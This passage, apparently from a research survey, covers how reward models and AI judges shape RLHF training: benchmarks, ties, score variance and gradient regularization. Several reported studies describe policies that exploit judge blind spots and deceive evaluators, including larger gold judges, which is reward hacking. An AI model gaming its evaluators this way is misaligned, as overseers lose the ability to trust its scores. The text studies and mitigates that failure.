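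An evaluator that shares the training judge's blind spot cannot reveal it and will score the resulting damage as an improvement. Here, reading the answers exposed the blind spot. The gold judge missed it despite being much larger than the training judge, and so did GPT-4.1, despite comparing answers in pairs instead of scoring them one at a time.

Training the small judge on the gold judge's reasoning may explain both the high scores and the deception. A small judge that learns to reason like the gold judge probably picks up many of its weaknesses, so a policy that fools one can also fool the other. A judge trained only on scores has more weaknesses that the gold judge doesn't share, so the gold judge can detect when a policy exploits them. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits their finding that the high gold scores depended on training with the gold judge's reasoning.

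### Correcting one weakness

A more limited improvement in a judge can have a more limited effect. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, tested whether reward models can match answers to questions. They paired similar questions, such as what RAM and ROM stand for, and checked whether a reward model preferred the matching answer. Standard reward models chose correctly 54 percent of the time, barely better than chance, while people were correct 83 percent of the time.

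The researchers trained one policy with a standard reward model and another with a reward model trained on such pairs. Human raters then scored the policies' answers to 500 questions from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site.

| | Standard reward model | Reward model trained on paired questions |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 92.4% | 92.2% |
| Usefulness | 50.9% | 57.8% |
| Factual accuracy | 49.1% | 50.0% |

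Only the change in usefulness was statistically significant. This makes sense, since a reward model that ignores the details of a question will give high scores to answers that are on topic but do not address it. The better reward model scored barely higher on the usual test, which checks whether a reward model correctly ranks two answers to the same question. A developer who relied on that test would have seen no reason to prefer the better model.

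### Judge benchmarks and trained policies

Developers often choose reward models by their scores on public benchmarks. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark in which a reward model usually has to pick the only good answer out of four, and tests whether scores on it predict practical results.

Reward models with higher benchmark scores tended to make better choices in best-of-N selection, with a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark score and the quality of the choices. The researchers had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers to questions from seven standard tests.

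For reinforcement learning, low benchmark scores identified bad reward models, but differences among higher scores did not predict which reward model would train a better policy. The researchers trained the same policy, Tulu 3 8B, with each of 17 reward models. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 across nine tests. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 led to about the same result, close to the 60.3 of a version trained directly on preference pairs without a reward model.

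Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse at training the policy. These were built from a different version of Llama than the policy, or trained on different kinds of prompts. This complicates the earlier warning about judges that resemble the policy. A related judge may share the policy's mistakes but also be better at telling the policy's answers apart.

An earlier study, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), found that among the best reward models of the time, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse policies.

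Best-of-N selection resembles a benchmark because the reward model ranks answers from a fixed policy, and only the order of the scores matters. In reinforcement learning, the answers keep changing as the policy trains, and the distances between scores also matter.

### Answers shift during training

A benchmark tests a judge on a fixed set of answers, usually from other models, but during training the judge scores only the policy's answers, which shift toward whatever the judge overrates. In Wang's runs, a judge that never changed passed 45 percent of wrong answers at the start and nearly all wrong answers later. Benchmark accuracy also does not account for how often the policy makes each mistake.

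A reward model's accuracy can depend a lot on which model wrote the answers, even before policy training starts. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one reward model on comparisons between the policy's own answers and another on comparisons between other models' answers. The first ranked 66 percent of the policy's answer pairs correctly and 63 percent of the other models' pairs. The second ranked 59 percent of the policy's pairs correctly and 76 percent of the other models' pairs. A benchmark made of other models' answers would strongly favor the second, but reward models of that kind were poor at training the policy and tended to cause reward hacking.

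### Tied scores teach nothing

GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every answer gets the same score, and partial ties also waste information. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of eight answers, of which six score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0. Fifteen of the 28 pairs are tied. Each of the six top answers has an advantage of +0.44, and the worst has −2.40. The policy learns to avoid the worst answer but does not learn which of the six is best.

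Zhang and colleagues trained small policies on open-ended medical and scientific questions, with a list of criteria for each question. In one version, the judge marked each criterion true or false. In the other, it gave a rating from 0 to 10. Ratings reduced ties in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject.

Policies trained with ratings scored higher in 10 of 16 comparisons. That alone is weak evidence, as 16 coin tosses give at least 10 heads about 23 percent of the time. But with the more capable judge, gpt-oss-20b, policies trained with ratings scored higher in seven of eight comparisons, even though using ratings made that judge less accurate in all four settings tested. Here, a judge that was slightly less accurate but made finer distinctions seems to have trained better policies. Most of the gains were only a point or two out of 100.

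When the judge assessed all criteria in one call instead of one at a time, accuracy and training results both tended to be worse. More groups ended in complete ties, and a small judge became more lenient, especially toward criteria that were not near the end of the list.

The order of verdict and explanation also seemed to matter. Policies did best in 12 of 16 settings when the judge gave its verdict first and explained it afterward. In Liu and colleagues' results, by contrast, reasoning first led to higher gold scores. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge's reasoning can lead it to a wrong verdict. This does not explain why judges that gave their verdict first also did better than judges that gave no explanation, because an explanation written after the verdict cannot have informed it. That difference may come from the wording of the instructions or from chance.

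### Low-variance rewards teach slowly

Razin and colleagues also prove that training is slow when a reward model gives nearly the same score to all the answers a policy is likely to produce, even if it ranks them accurately. The minimum time to reach a given improvement grows with the inverse cube root of the variance of those scores, so a variance 1,000 times lower makes the minimum 10 times longer.

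A very inaccurate reward model can train a policy faster than a perfectly accurate one. Suppose there are 100 possible answers, and a reward model gives the best one a very high score but ranks the other 99 in reverse order. It ranks only 99 of the 4,950 pairs correctly, or 2 percent, yet it pushes the policy directly toward the best answer. A reward model that ranks every pair correctly but gives the likely answers nearly equal scores barely moves the policy.

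The researchers tested this with Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, and used another reward model as the gold standard. They also made a version of the gold standard with the same ranking but scores closer together. All scores were on a common scale.

| Source of reward | Variance of scores | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on the policy's answers | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
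| Reward model trained on a half-and-half mixture | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Reward model trained on other models' answers | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Gold standard | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold standard, squeezed | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed version improved the policy much more slowly than the less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes through the data, one imperfect reward model raised the gold score faster than training on the gold standard itself. After one pass, the improvement correlated at 0.83 with the variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation with improvement, at 0.94. These correlations come from only a few reward models, one of them designed to be accurate but uninformative, so they do not show that accuracy is generally harmful.

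Accuracy becomes more important as training continues. With the imperfect reward models, the gold score leveled off sooner and sometimes fell. In a second experiment with public reward models, the reward model with the highest variance produced the largest increase in reward, but not in gold score, because it was inaccurate. The best reward model also depended on the policy, since the same reward model can separate one policy's answers well and another's poorly.

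The training method affects how much low variance matters. Razin and colleagues mainly used RLOO, which compares each answer's score with the average of the others but does not divide by the standard deviation. GRPO does, so scores of 0.70 and 0.71 can produce the same advantages as scores of 0 and 1. Dividing should reduce the problem, except when scores are exactly tied, but it also magnifies tiny differences that may be meaningless.

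### Making do with a cheaper judge

A change to the training method can sometimes replace a better judge. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) start from the idea that exploits often lose their high score when the answer changes slightly. They penalize the size of the gradient, which measures how sharply the expected reward changes when the model's parameters change slightly. The penalty steers training toward policies whose reward does not depend on small details of the answer.

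The experiment used grade-school mathematics and two Qwen2.5 policies. The judge was a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had the correct answer and scored each solution from 1 to 5. The table shows test accuracy after training with this judge and with a rule-based checker.

| Policy | Penalty | Rule-based checker | AI judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | none | 52.1% | 20.7% | 31.4 points |
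| 0.5B | KL | 44.2% | 24.2% | 20.0 points |
| 0.5B | gradient | 56.2% | 41.0% | 15.2 points |
| 1.5B | none | 72.9% | 1.9% | 71.0 points |
| 1.5B | KL | 72.4% | 55.5% | 16.9 points |
| 1.5B | gradient | 75.7% | 67.8% | 7.9 points |

If the rule-based checker stands in for a flawless supervisor, the last column estimates how much of the judge's weakness passed through to accuracy. With the same judge, the gradient penalty cut this amount by about half for the smaller policy and by almost nine tenths for the larger one. Among several judges tried with the smaller policy, a weaker judge with the penalty led to about the same accuracy as a stronger judge without it. In a similar experiment, the penalty added about 0.09 seconds to each policy update, while generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

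The KL penalty also helped with the AI judge, especially for the larger policy. Gao and colleagues had found that the penalty had only the same effect as stopping training early. The two experiments used different judges and tasks, and Gao and colleagues warned that their result might depend on the training settings.

The gradient penalty should work best against narrow exploits. Ackermann and colleagues note that it could favor wrong answers if the judge overrates a broad region of them, because the gradient could be low there even though the scores are wrong. They did not observe this, but a general preference for long or confident answers might be an example, because small changes to an answer would not remove its advantage.
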